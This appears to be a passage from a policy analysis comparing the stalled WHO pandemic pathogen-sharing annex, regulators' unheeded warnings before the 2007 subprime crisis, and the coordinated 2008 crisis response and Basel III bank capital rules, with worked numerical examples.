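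The WHO Pandemic Agreement will bind only the states that ratify it. Governments had planned to finish it by May 2024 but needed another year. On 19 May 2025 a committee of the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO members, approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. Governments reached agreement partly by postponing the hardest question, how to share pathogens and the products that companies develop from them, to an annex that was due in May 2026. No state can sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and 60 states must ratify it before it takes effect.

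The United States is not part of these negotiations. President Trump cut ties with the WHO in May 2020, accusing it of helping China hide the outbreak, although recordings obtained by the Associated Press show that China had largely withheld information from the agency. His successor reversed the decision. Trump ordered a second withdrawal after returning to office in January 2025, and the American government says it took effect on 22 January 2026. Several of the largest vaccine makers are American, and the treaty would not oblige the American government to secure their participation.

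### Pathogens in exchange for vaccines

A new virus can appear anywhere, but most of the companies able to develop a vaccine quickly are in richer countries. The annex is supposed to set terms under which countries that find a dangerous pathogen quickly share samples and its genetic sequence in return for access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

Article 12 of the agreement contains the other side's main promise. According to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of their production during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least 10 per cent of production and reserve the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices. If those companies made 500 million doses in a month, the target would be 100 million,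 at least 50 million of them free. But the 20 per cent is a target, and the unfinished annex has yet to define a participating manufacturer.

Researchers also need a pathogen's sequence in the first days of an outbreak, while the vaccine a country expects in exchange may take a year. Once the country has posted the sequence openly, it has nothing left to bargain with. Poorer countries remember that rich ones bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines, and they want companies to sign contracts before seeing the data. In KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute says that they want "ironclad guarantees". The African countries propose to keep samples and data in national or regional hands. A manufacturer would have to accept the country's terms of access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before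 getting the samples and data, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026).

Richer countries accept the 20 per cent but don't want scientists to have to sign contracts to get data. They point to January 2020, when anyone could download the genome and start work. A researcher studying how a virus enters human cells has to combine its sequence with data on human proteins, and a closed database would make that harder. Some developed countries want access to be anonymous, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Nobody could then tell which companies had used a sequence and owed something in return.

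James Love, who directs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, has proposed leaving the data open and attaching the conditions to the products. A company would have to sign a contract before selling the resulting vaccine in a country. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, objects that a company approached years later "can just say no". Much would depend on how many large markets required a contract, since a manufacturer would lose little by giving up a few small ones.

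Negotiators also disagree about when the duties start. Some, mostly from developed countries, want states to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Other states want to assess the risk first, because a laboratory may find a new virus in a remote animal population that threatens nobody yet. Several developing countries say that if they must share pathogens from smaller outbreaks, they should also receive products during those outbreaks, before anyone declares a pandemic emergency. These details come from Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, who writes for the Third World Network and relies largely on unnamed delegates. (PABS stands for pathogen access and benefit-sharing.)

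### Slow consensus or fading will?

Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline, and the assembly gave them until May 2027. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. The WHO reported "significant progress" on access and benefits, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds will follow in January, February and March.

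There is a reasonable case for patience. The previous revision of the regulations took about a decade, and governments have already agreed on the treaty itself and on the principle of exchange. Ramakrishnan found that delegates' positions were converging in September and that, given the stakes, they were in no hurry. A majority could perhaps adopt a text sooner, but it would achieve little if the countries where new viruses appear, or the countries where companies make vaccines, refused to ratify it.

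Others think time is running out. The warning in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) comes from someone who helped shape the original accord. Alexandra Phelan, a health lawyer at Johns Hopkins University, told KBIA that countries still seemed to be negotiating in good faith but that this could erode. Meanwhile, the United States is offering individual countries health aid in return for pathogen data. Moon compares these deals to termites in the wood of an unfinished house, because a country that has already traded its data needs the common system less.

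Richer countries resisted similar commitments when the pandemic was at its worst, so fading political will does not explain the dispute over the annex very well. In May 2020 the WHO opened a pool for sharing the know-how, patents and data behind COVID-19 products. A year later, 41 countries supported it in principle but nobody had contributed anything. A proposal by India and South Africa to waive intellectual property rules for vaccines was also meeting opposition. If governments had tried to finish the treaty in the six months that the Independent Panel proposed, they would probably have had the same argument about who gets the vaccines.

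Because of the delay, however, they lost the chance of American participation. American officials took part in the negotiations until January 2025, and their government might have signed a treaty finished before then. The Senate might still have refused to approve it, and a later president could have withdrawn.

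## Mortgage lending and the warnings before the 2007 crisis

The American mortgage boom of the early 2000s enriched lenders, brokers, investors and many homeowners while the danger grew, whereas hardly anyone earns money from a pandemic before it arrives. Restraining the boom also required no treaty, because the homes and most of the lenders were in the United States, and American agencies already had the power to regulate much of the lending. The case therefore helps to separate the problem of getting governments to cooperate from that of getting even one government to act on a warning, two problems that are mixed together in the pandemic record.

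### How subprime lending grew

A subprime mortgage is a higher-interest home loan to a borrower with a weak credit record. In 2001 these loans made up less than a tenth of new American mortgage lending. By 2006 they had reached $600 billion a year, or 23.5 per cent of the total, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

The change was much harder to see in the stock of existing mortgages. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues report in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2009) that the subprime share of outstanding loans rose only from 12.3 per cent at the end of 2004 to 13.7 per cent two years later. Subprime borrowers tended to sell or refinance sooner than others, so their loans left the stock more quickly.

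Rising house prices kept defaults low. Suppose a family owes $190,000 on a $200,000 house and can no longer make the payments. If the price has risen by 10 per cent, the family can sell for $220,000 and repay the loan, but if it has fallen by 10 per cent, a sale brings only $180,000 and the lender will probably foreclose. By April 2006 one bank had noticed this pattern in local figures. Payments were late on 2 per cent of subprime loans in Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88 per cent since the borrowers took out their loans, and on 20 per cent in Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen only 6 per cent.

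*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) reports that home prices across 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006. Growth slowed sharply in the first half of 2006, and prices were falling by the end of the third quarter. Subprime loans made in the first quarter of 2006 reached, within six or seven months, a foreclosure level that 2004 loans had taken 13 months to reach, Bear Stearns analysts said in Asset Securitization Report's *Defaults higher in newer subprime* (2006). Most borrowers who defaulted on loans with low introductory interest rates did so long before the first rate increase, although many commentators later blamed the jump in rates that typically came after two years.

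### How pooling loans hid the danger

Lenders sold most of these loans. Banks pooled them and sold investors claims on the pool's payments, a process called securitisation. Junior claims took the first losses, which protected the senior ones.

Suppose a pool contains two loans, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, and the senior claim loses money only if both default. The chance of a loss is 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1) if the defaults are independent, but 10 per cent if the loans always default together. The average number of defaults is the same in both cases, so investors who know only the average cannot tell how risky the senior claim is.

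A fall in house prices raised the risk of default on many mortgages at once, but this was hard to see in good years. Suppose two loans each have a 5 per cent chance of default in nine years out of ten, and a 55 per cent chance in the tenth, when prices fall. Within any given year, they default independently. Overall, each loan has a 10 per cent chance of default, and the chance that both default is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25 per cent. An analyst with records only from ordinary years would estimate that chance at 0.05², or 0.25 per cent, which is a thirteenth of the true figure.

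Analysts had little data on how subprime loans would perform when house prices fell, because such loans barely existed before 1998 and the databases that banks used contained hardly any sustained falls in house prices. The rating agencies' record was reassuring. Standard & Poor's gave its top rating, AAA, to 6,137 mortgage securities between 1978 and 2004, and only 0.07 per cent of them had defaulted. Banks then pooled junior claims from many securities into new ones, called collateralised debt obligations, and sold senior claims on those. This second round of pooling gave little protection if the underlying loans failed together.

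### Who could have acted

The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 (HOEPA) gave the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, the power to ban unfair or deceptive practices by any mortgage lender, including lenders that no federal agency supervised. In 2000 a report from HUD, the federal housing department, listed lending to people who could not repay among the practices that needed reform. But the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the Federal Reserve made only minimal changes to its rules.

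The Federal Reserve did not use its power under the 1994 law broadly until July 2008, when it issued a rule covering virtually all subprime loans. The rule prohibited lenders from ignoring a borrower's ability to repay, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Highlights of Final Rule Amending Home Mortgage Provisions of Regulation Z* (2008). A lender could comply partly by checking that the borrower could afford the highest payment due in the first seven years. By the time the rule was issued, lenders were making almost no subprime loans. Since the rule relied on the 1994 law, the Federal Reserve could probably have issued something similar years earlier.

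Around 2000, Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, privately urged the Federal Reserve to examine mortgage lenders affiliated with national banks, but its chairman, Alan Greenspan, refused, according to a New York Times report that Zirkin (2009) quoted to Congress. Greenspan later said that examining so many small lenders would have taken a huge effort and might have reduced the supply of subprime credit. By early 2004 the Federal Reserve had begun some consumer protection examinations of lenders owned by bank holding companies, according to National Mortgage News' *Fed eyes holding company subprime lending* (2004). Its authority to examine these lenders was less clear than its power to write lending rules, and Congress's audit office asked lawmakers to clarify that authority.

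Several states had passed laws against abusive lending. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks, ruled that many of these laws did not apply to national banks or their subsidiaries. John Dugan, who became head of the agency the following year, defended its record before the Inquiry Commission. He said that most mortgage brokers were "virtually unregulated" and that competition from them had pushed regulated banks to lower their standards, though not as far (Dugan 2010).

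The law professor Patricia McCoy also blamed the agencies. She told Congress that lenders shopped for the easiest legal regime, and that their ability to switch regulators pressured both state and federal officials to relax standards (McCoy 2009). This resembles a race between governments, because a regulator who was strict alone would lose banks to another. National banks' fees also paid for the Comptroller's office, which gave it a financial reason to keep them. But regulators already had a way out of the race, because a national rule from the Federal Reserve would have applied to every lender.

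Two other federal efforts had little effect. In September 2004 Chris Swecker, a senior FBI official, warned publicly that mortgage fraud could become an epidemic and do as much damage as the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. But the FBI had moved many of its financial crime investigators to counter-terrorism after the attacks of 2001 and lacked the staff to pursue most cases. In October 2006 federal bank regulators issued guidance on mortgages that let borrowers postpone paying principal and sometimes part of the interest. The regulators asked banks to check that customers could afford the higher payments later. They had proposed the guidance in December 2005, and house prices were already falling by the time they issued it. The guidance did not cover the most common subprime loans, which the regulators addressed in a separate statement in mid-2007.

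### The warnings and the official view

In 2003 Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, argued at the annual conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that low inflation did not guarantee financial stability. They said credit and asset prices could still rise together for years and then collapse, so central banks should sometimes raise interest rates to restrain a boom even when inflation was low. Greenspan and many others thought that central banks could not reliably identify a bubble and would do better to limit the damage after it burst.

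Raghuram Rajan, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), addressed the same conference in 2005. He argued that financial firms' pay practices encouraged managers to take risks that brought steady gains in most years and a severe loss in a rare bad one. He also warned that in a crisis banks might stop lending to each other. That year's conference celebrated Greenspan's long chairmanship, and Lawrence Summers, a former treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper misguided.

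Borio, White and Rajan described weaknesses in the financial system but did not predict a subprime crisis or say when one would come. The Center for Responsible Lending, an American consumer group, was more specific. In December 2006 it predicted an epidemic of foreclosures on subprime loans, a forecast that some industry representatives called overly pessimistic. A few months later the group's representative, Nassar, told Congress that events were as bad as the forecast or worse.

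On 28 March 2007 Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, told Congress that the effect of subprime problems on the wider economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained". His view had some basis, since subprime loans were only about an eighth of outstanding mortgages. But investors did not know which banks would bear the losses, and when they began to pull back in August, the trouble spread far beyond subprime lending. It led to a worldwide panic and government rescues of banks in 2008.

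The IMF monitors its members' economies partly to give governments an outside opinion. But its views on the United States closely followed those of the Federal Reserve, according to VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama*. Even after American house prices began to fall, the IMF expected no serious consequences for the financial system or for other countries. In 2011, the IMF's own Independent Evaluation Office found that the IMF's managers were still confident in the summer of 2008 that the United States had avoided a hard landing. The office blamed "groupthink, intellectual capture" and a general belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major financial crisis, in a passage quoted by Tax Research UK's *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011).

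Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then head of the IMF, called its failure to warn early and clearly a "humbling fact", according to Institutional Investor's *Financial Crisis Post-Mortem*. In their reply to the evaluation, IMF staff said future work had to lead to frank discussion of dangers, at least in private when public discussion was impossible. An institution that relies on its members' cooperation, and whose words can frighten markets, may find it hard to warn openly even when its economists are worried. The IMF's more basic problem during the boom was that its official assessments stayed close to Washington's, even though it employed Rajan as its chief economist until the end of 2006.

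### A crash that analysts described and thought unlikely

Investors had stronger reasons than officials to study the danger, because their own money was at risk. Gerardi and colleagues asked what these investors could have known in 2005. They expressed the growth in foreclosures as

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

where f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. Investors might have misjudged how strongly foreclosures respond to prices (df/dp), or how prices would change (dp/dt).

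To test whether anyone could have estimated how sensitive foreclosures were to house prices (df/dp), Gerardi and colleagues built models from data available at the end of 2004 and then added the price changes that followed. Their best model for Massachusetts accounted for about 85 per cent of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among people who had bought homes with subprime loans in 2004, and 63 per cent among those who had bought in 2005. A version with data going back to 1990 accounted for only about half of the foreclosures in the first group and a third in the second. The estimates were imprecise, but an analyst who knew that prices would fall could have predicted a sharp rise in foreclosures.

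Gerardi and colleagues also read what five large banks had written at the time. In August 2005 one bank set out five scenarios for house prices and gave each a probability.

| House prices | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 15% |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% |
| Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% |
| No growth for three years, then 5% a year | 15% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% |

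The bank called the last scenario a "meltdown" and estimated that investors in a typical pool of subprime loans would lose 17.1 per cent of the original principal. House prices fell slightly faster than in the scenario, and by 2008 market prices implied losses of 17 to 22 per cent on similar pools. The bank had closely predicted the consequences of a crash. But it gave the crash a probability of 5 per cent, which added only 0.05 × 17.1, or about 0.9 percentage points, to the expected loss. A probability of 30 per cent would have added 5.1 points and made the securities look much less attractive.

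Other analysts were just as confident about house prices. One bank considered a national fall a remote risk because annual prices had not fallen since at least 1972. A rival pointed out that this was true only before adjusting for inflation. Another bank reported falling prices in its updates from December 2006 to March 2007 but kept finding signs of "stabilization", and its November 2007 update began with the word "UGLY!"

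Standard & Poor's made a different mistake, which was to underestimate the losses that a fall in house prices would cause. In September 2005 it considered a scenario with house prices falling 30 per cent for half the loans in a pool and 10 per cent for the rest, and predicted losses of only 5.8 per cent. Analysts at one bank objected that this was less than half their own estimate for the same scenario.

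Deborah Lucas, an economist who commented on the study, doubted that analysts' published reports revealed what investors believed. She thought many investors must have known that large losses were possible but had no incentive to avoid them. The banks in the study also sold mortgage securities, which gave their analysts a reason to sound optimistic. If Lucas is right, clearer warnings would have changed little, and investors needed to bear more of the losses themselves.

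If Gerardi and colleagues are right, banks already knew how much damage falling house prices would do, so a useful warning had to give them a reason to think a fall was more likely. But economists disagreed about whether houses were overpriced. A regulator could have avoided that dispute by requiring banks to hold enough capital to survive the crash, regardless of its probability.

### What insiders did with their own homes

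In emails that emerged in later lawsuits, bankers called some mortgage securities garbage, which suggests they knew a crash was coming and kept selling. Cheng and colleagues tested this by looking at how people in the business handled their own homes. They drew 400 securitisation managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the registration list for the industry's largest conference in 2006. For comparison, they chose 400 equity analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. They used public records to trace each person's home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010.

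The results for 2005 show that managers were buying more homes during the boom. If they had expected a crash, they should have sold homes, or at least avoided buying more.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners, 2005 | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

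After adjustment for age and for whether people already owned several homes, the managers made 6.8 more of these purchases per 100 homeowners than the equity analysts, too large a difference to plausibly be due to chance. The gap was smaller in 2004 and 2006 and could be due to chance in those years, as could the gap with lawyers in all three years. The lack of any sign that the managers held back is therefore stronger evidence against secret foresight than the fact that they bought more than others.

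By the end of 2010, trading homes had left the managers with returns 3.8 percentage points lower than if they had kept the homes they owned in 2000. The shortfall was 2.0 points for each comparison group. Managers who sold mortgage securities did worse than those who bought them, although the sellers are most often accused of having known that the housing market was in trouble.

Large bonuses might explain some of the purchases. Managers who bought homes during the boom had incomes 37 per cent higher, on average, than those who had bought before it, compared with 16 per cent for equity analysts. People who expected their bonuses to end might have bought more cautiously relative to their income, but Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers did. The records do not cover other investments, so some managers could have bet against housing elsewhere, though this was difficult and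 expensive. The managers also did not buy in the subprime market, and they could have thought particular loans worthless while still expecting house prices in general to hold up.

The two studies are consistent, since someone who puts the chance of a crash at 5 per cent may still buy a holiday home. They suggest that many insiders had no clear warning to pass on, so better protection for whistleblowers would not have been enough. Outsiders would have had to persuade people whose pay and experience both led them to believe that housing was safe.

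### Regulators did not need to predict the crash

Sincere optimism about house prices explains the banks' behaviour better than it explains the Federal Reserve's. Gramlich objected to loans that borrowers could not afford. Such loans harmed borrowers even if prices kept rising, because a family that sold to avoid default still lost its home. Officials did not need to predict a crash to make lenders check borrowers' ability to repay.

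In 2011 the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable. Its prime example was the Federal Reserve's "pivotal failure" to set prudent lending standards, according to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*. The majority also found that people in power had ignored or discounted warnings. On this account, more warnings would have helped little, because Greenspan and his colleagues had already received several and were reluctant to restrict lending. They may have been reluctant because they shared the industry's belief that markets would correct bad lending by themselves, which is a milder form of regulatory capture than corruption.

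Four of the ten commissioners dissented. Three of them argued that the crisis had many interacting causes, as R Street (2016) summarises, and rejected the claim that stricter regulation would have prevented it. They pointed out that several European countries had housing bubbles or bank failures under different rules. This is a good reason to doubt that American regulators alone caused the crisis, but it does not show that an earlier lending rule would have been useless.

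The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed government policies to expand home ownership. He claimed that by 2007 these policies had led to 27 million subprime and other risky mortgages, half of all outstanding mortgages. The figure came from his colleague Edward Pinto and depended on a broad definition of a risky loan. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, disputed it. The companies that collected mortgage payments classified only 12 to 14 per cent of loans as subprime.

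It is uncertain how much a lending rule adopted in, say, 2003 would have achieved. Gerardi and colleagues found that looser lending standards could explain only part of the rise in defaults, and that falling house prices mattered more. But they took no position on whether easy credit had pushed prices up in the first place. A rule that excluded many unaffordable loans would have protected many of the borrowers Gramlich was worried about, and if easy credit had pushed prices up, the rule would also have restrained the boom.

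## The joint response to the 2008 crisis and the bank rules that followed

Governments had failed to restrain the mortgage boom, but once the banks began to fail they coordinated within a few weeks, without a treaty obliging them to. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. By mid-October, central banks on both sides of the Atlantic had cut interest rates together, the Federal Reserve had offered its main counterparts unlimited dollars, and rich countries were putting public money into their banks.

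### How dollars reached foreign banks

Many foreign banks had bought American mortgage securities with short-term dollar loans that they had to keep renewing. When the securities lost value, some of these banks struggled to renew the loans, according to Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines*. Their own central banks, such as the European Central Bank (ECB), couldn't fully solve the problem because they can't create dollars.

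The Federal Reserve supplied dollars to foreign central banks through swap lines, which are agreements to exchange currencies for a limited time. For example, if a euro were worth $1.40, the European Central Bank would exchange €10 billion for $14 billion.

1. The Federal Reserve credits the ECB's account in New York with $14 billion, and the ECB credits the Federal Reserve with €10 billion. The euros serve as collateral, as Money and Banking's *Central Bank Liquidity Swaps* explains.
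2. The ECB lends the dollars to European banks that need them.
3. When the swap ends, between one day and three months later, the ECB returns the $14 billion with interest and gets its €10 billion back. Both sides use the original exchange rate, so neither loses if the euro has fallen.

If a European bank failed to repay, the ECB would take the loss, because the Federal Reserve had lent nothing to that bank. The Federal Reserve therefore did not have to judge the health of banks it did not supervise.

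The Federal Reserve opened its first swap lines with foreign central banks in December 2007, and by the end of October 2008 there were 14. Lending through the lines reached a one-day peak of $583 billion in December 2008, according to *Federal Reserve Financial Crisis Response*. That was about a quarter of the Federal Reserve's assets. The lines expired in February 2010, and the foreign central banks met their obligations in full, according to the Federal Reserve's *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines*.

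The United States had selfish reasons to help. Foreign banks without dollars would have had to sell American assets into a falling market or compete for scarce dollar loans, which would have raised borrowing costs for Americans too. Bordo, Humpage and Schwartz (2014), in *The Evolution of the Federal Reserve Swap Lines since 1962*, add that swaps calm a crisis partly by showing that central banks are cooperating.

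Emergency dollar lending is close to what Hirshleifer called a best-shot good, where the largest single contribution determines how much everyone gets. One willing central bank was enough, whereas disease surveillance may fail because of one unprepared country. But that central bank could also choose whom to help. In October 2008 the Federal Reserve opened lines of $30 billion each to Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea, and it turned down other countries, including Indonesia. It did not have to publicly explain its decisions at the time. According to *The Federal Reserve’s dollar swap lines*, disclosures did not show until December 2010 that most of the Fed's main crisis operations had primarily helped foreign banks, especially European ones.

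The swap line arrangement has lasted. The Federal Reserve reopened five lines in May 2010, when European banks were again short of dollars, and made them permanent in October 2013, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Swap Lines*. In March 2020 it again extended swap lines to 14 central banks, and lending reached $449 billion that May, according to Exante Data's *Fed swap lines during the 2020 global pandemic*.

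### Unilateral guarantees, then a common plan

Governments were slower than central banks to cooperate. On 30 September 2008 Ireland guaranteed the deposits and most other debts of six banks without consulting its neighbours. The guarantee covered about €400 billion, more than twice the country's annual output. Savers in Britain began moving money to Irish banks, which weakened British banks when they most needed deposits. On 4 October the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy met in Paris and promised to coordinate. The next day the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, surprised other governments by publicly guaranteeing German savings. Each guarantee made it harder for other countries to go without one, just as each export ban on masks in 2020 made it harder for other countries not to impose their own. Ireland eventually spent about €64 billion on its banks and needed loans from the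 European Union and the IMF.

On 8 October the central banks of the United States, the euro area, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland jointly announced interest rate cuts, most of them half a percentage point. China's central bank cut its rates the same day. But Britain also used an anti-terrorism law that day to freeze the British assets of Landsbanki, a failed Icelandic bank with about 300,000 British savers.

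Two days later the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Washington and agreed on a one-page, five-point plan. They promised to prevent the failure of important banks, restore lending between banks, help banks raise capital from public or private sources, protect deposits and restart the market for mortgage securities. The plan set no amounts and left each government to choose its methods. Britain had already announced that it would buy shares in its banks and guarantee their new borrowing. Euro-area leaders adopted a similar approach on 12 October, and on 14 October the United States offered its banks up to $250 billion in capital.

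The G7 plan probably helped by making it easier for governments to copy Britain at about the same time. If only one country had rescued its banks, they might have looked weaker than their foreign rivals. A country that refused to rescue its banks might have lost deposits to countries with guarantees.

### What the G20 leaders added

The G20, which consisted of 19 large economies and the European Union, had been a forum for finance ministers. Its leaders met for the first time on 14 and 15 November 2008, in Washington. They agreed on a long list of regulatory reforms and promised not to raise new trade barriers for a year. By March 2009, the World Bank had found that 17 members had restricted trade anyway, though most of the measures were small.

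At their London summit on 2 April 2009, the leaders announced a programme of $1.1 trillion:

| Purpose | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Extra resources for the IMF to lend | 500 |
| New IMF reserve assets, shared among its members | 250 |
| Support for trade finance | 250 |
| Extra lending by development banks | 100 |

Some of this was not new, since Japan and the European Union had each promised the IMF about $100 billion before the summit. The leaders also said that their governments' extra spending and tax cuts would total $5 trillion by the end of 2010, but this was the sum of national plans already under way. China had announced its stimulus of 4 trillion yuan, then about $590 billion, a few days before the first summit, and the US Congress had passed a $787 billion package in February. The extra money for the IMF is better evidence of coordination than the stimulus, because a country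 has less reason to contribute if others do not.

### A board without legal powers

The London summit also created the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which later proposals for an international AI body used as a model. It replaced a smaller forum that rich countries had set up in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis. Its members now include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the European Union, along with bodies such as the IMF. They look for weaknesses in the financial system, coordinate the committees that write financial standards and check whether members apply them. Each year the FSB publishes a list of banks whose failure could endanger the world economy.

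The Financial Stability Board's charter creates no legal rights or obligations. The board's members decide by consensus and cannot fine a government or overrule a national regulator, but they promise to apply the agreed standards and to let other members review their compliance.

The main standards for banks come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors founded in 1974. Its decisions have no legal force, so each government must write them into its own rules. In 2010 the committee agreed on Basel III, which requires banks to fund more of their lending with capital. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything.

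Under Basel III a bank needs common equity, the most reliable form of capital, worth at least 4.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. The previous minimum was 2 per cent. It also needs a buffer of 2.5 per cent, and a bank that dips into the buffer must limit dividends and bonuses. The risk weights make safer assets count for less. Suppose a bank has these assets:

| Asset | Value ($bn) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted value ($bn) |
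|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 40 | 35% | 14 |
| Company loans | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Total | 100 | | 64 |

The bank has borrowed $95 billion, mostly from depositors, and the other $5 billion is common equity. It has $64 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio is 7.8 per cent, which meets the combined requirement of 7 per cent. If it then loses $1.5 billion on company loans, its equity falls to $3.5 billion and its risk-weighted assets to $62.5 billion. The ratio is now 5.6 per cent, so the bank must limit dividends, but it remains solvent. If it had held only the old minimum of 2 per cent, it would have had $1.28 billion of equity, and the same loss would have made it insolvent.

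Large banks can use their own models to set risk weights. If this bank's models gave its mortgages a weight of 15 per cent and its company loans 60 per cent, its risk-weighted assets would shrink from $64 billion to $36 billion, and it would need only $2.52 billion of equity to meet the 7 per cent requirement. Basel III limits this in two ways. The leverage ratio requires capital worth 3 per cent of total assets regardless of risk weights, or $3 billion here. The output floor, which the committee added in 2017, stops a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of the total under standard weights. The floor for this bank would be $46.4 billion, so it would need about $3.25 billion of equity.

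### Why countries adopted standards they could ignore

By 2015 every member of the Basel Committee had put the core capital rules into force. The common equity of large international banks rose from about 7 per cent of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13 per cent in 2020. By contrast, most states missed the deadline for building the core capacities required by the International Health Regulations, although those rules were legally binding.

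One reason for the difference is that governments had just been hurt by one another's mistakes, since losses on American mortgages had brought down banks in Europe. Stricter capital rules also protect the country that adopts them, because its own taxpayers will probably have to rescue its banks if they fail. The main argument against adopting such rules alone is that business may move to countries with looser ones, which a common standard makes less likely. This situation resembles the trust dilemma, in which a state is willing to hold back if it expects others to do the same.

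Coordination was also easier because a few financial centres host most of the large international banks. Their supervisors had worked together on the Basel Committee for decades and had an earlier set of standards to revise, so they agreed on the main rules within about two years of Lehman's failure. By contrast, governments negotiating the pandemic treaty had to reconcile the positions of nearly every country.

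Access to foreign markets gives countries outside the main financial centres a reason to comply with international bank rules. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a capital standard and indicated that they might apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan, whose banks held less capital, joined a wider agreement the next year. A bank from a country with weak rules may still face extra checks abroad or have to pay more to borrow.

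The Basel Committee has reviewed its members' bank rules since 2012, and several countries corrected theirs during the reviews. But in 2014 the committee graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", and the EU kept some of the exceptions that led to this grade. Peer review seems to have worked better at correcting details than at making a powerful member give up something it valued.

Countries may also have complied because the standards required little of them. Banks had until 2019 to meet the main requirements in full. The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argued in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013) that banks should hold equity worth 20 to 30 per cent of their total assets. Under that rule, the bank in the example would need at least $20 billion in equity, compared with $4.48 billion under Basel III's standard weights. Far fewer governments would probably have adopted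 such a rule voluntarily.

### Did the system work?

In *The System Worked* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that international cooperation prevented a second Great Depression. The economic historians Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke had found that world industrial output initially fell about as fast in the 2008 crisis as it did after 1929. But trade and output recovered much sooner than they had in the 1930s, and there was no general tariff war. Drezner partly credits the G20, the IMF, central banks and the quick agreement on Basel III.

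Eric Helleiner, also a political scientist, thinks the crisis changed little. In *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014) he argues that the G20 summits mattered less than the Federal Reserve's lending, that the dollar remained dominant, and that the new regulations and the FSB were weaker than their supporters claimed. The historian Adam Tooze goes further on the dollar in *Crashed* (2018). He argues that the Federal Reserve became a lender of last resort to the world's banks, with little public debate, and that this left other countries more dependent on decisions made in Washington.

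Drezner and Helleiner can both be largely right, because Drezner asks whether governments avoided a depression and Helleiner asks whether they reformed the financial system. They disagree about how much the summits contributed. The timing supports Helleiner, since China and the United States launched their stimulus programmes before the London summit, and the largest swap lines were open before the G20 leaders first met. Drezner's case is stronger on trade, although existing trade rules and companies' reliance on foreign suppliers might have prevented a tariff war without the G20's pledge.

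If Tooze is right, the 2008 response is weaker evidence that governments can coordinate in general, because it depended heavily on the Federal Reserve, which could supply dollars through swap lines and would have suffered if it had refused. The Fed reopened swap lines in 2020, under a president who was sceptical of international cooperation, so they have survived at least one change in American politics. A future American government could still object to them.

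### Loosening the rules, and waiting for others

In 2018 the US Congress raised the size at which banks automatically face stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The following year the Federal Reserve relaxed its rules for many banks below the new threshold. One of these was Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and had invested heavily in long-term bonds. The bonds lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Two more American banks, Signature and First Republic, had failed by early May.

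The Federal Reserve's own review blamed the managers of Silicon Valley Bank and its supervisors, and found that the looser rules had hindered supervision. But weak American rules cannot explain the collapse of Credit Suisse that March. The bank was fully subject to Basel III and had reported a capital ratio of 14.1 per cent at the end of 2022. Its customers lost confidence in it and left, and the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to a rival.

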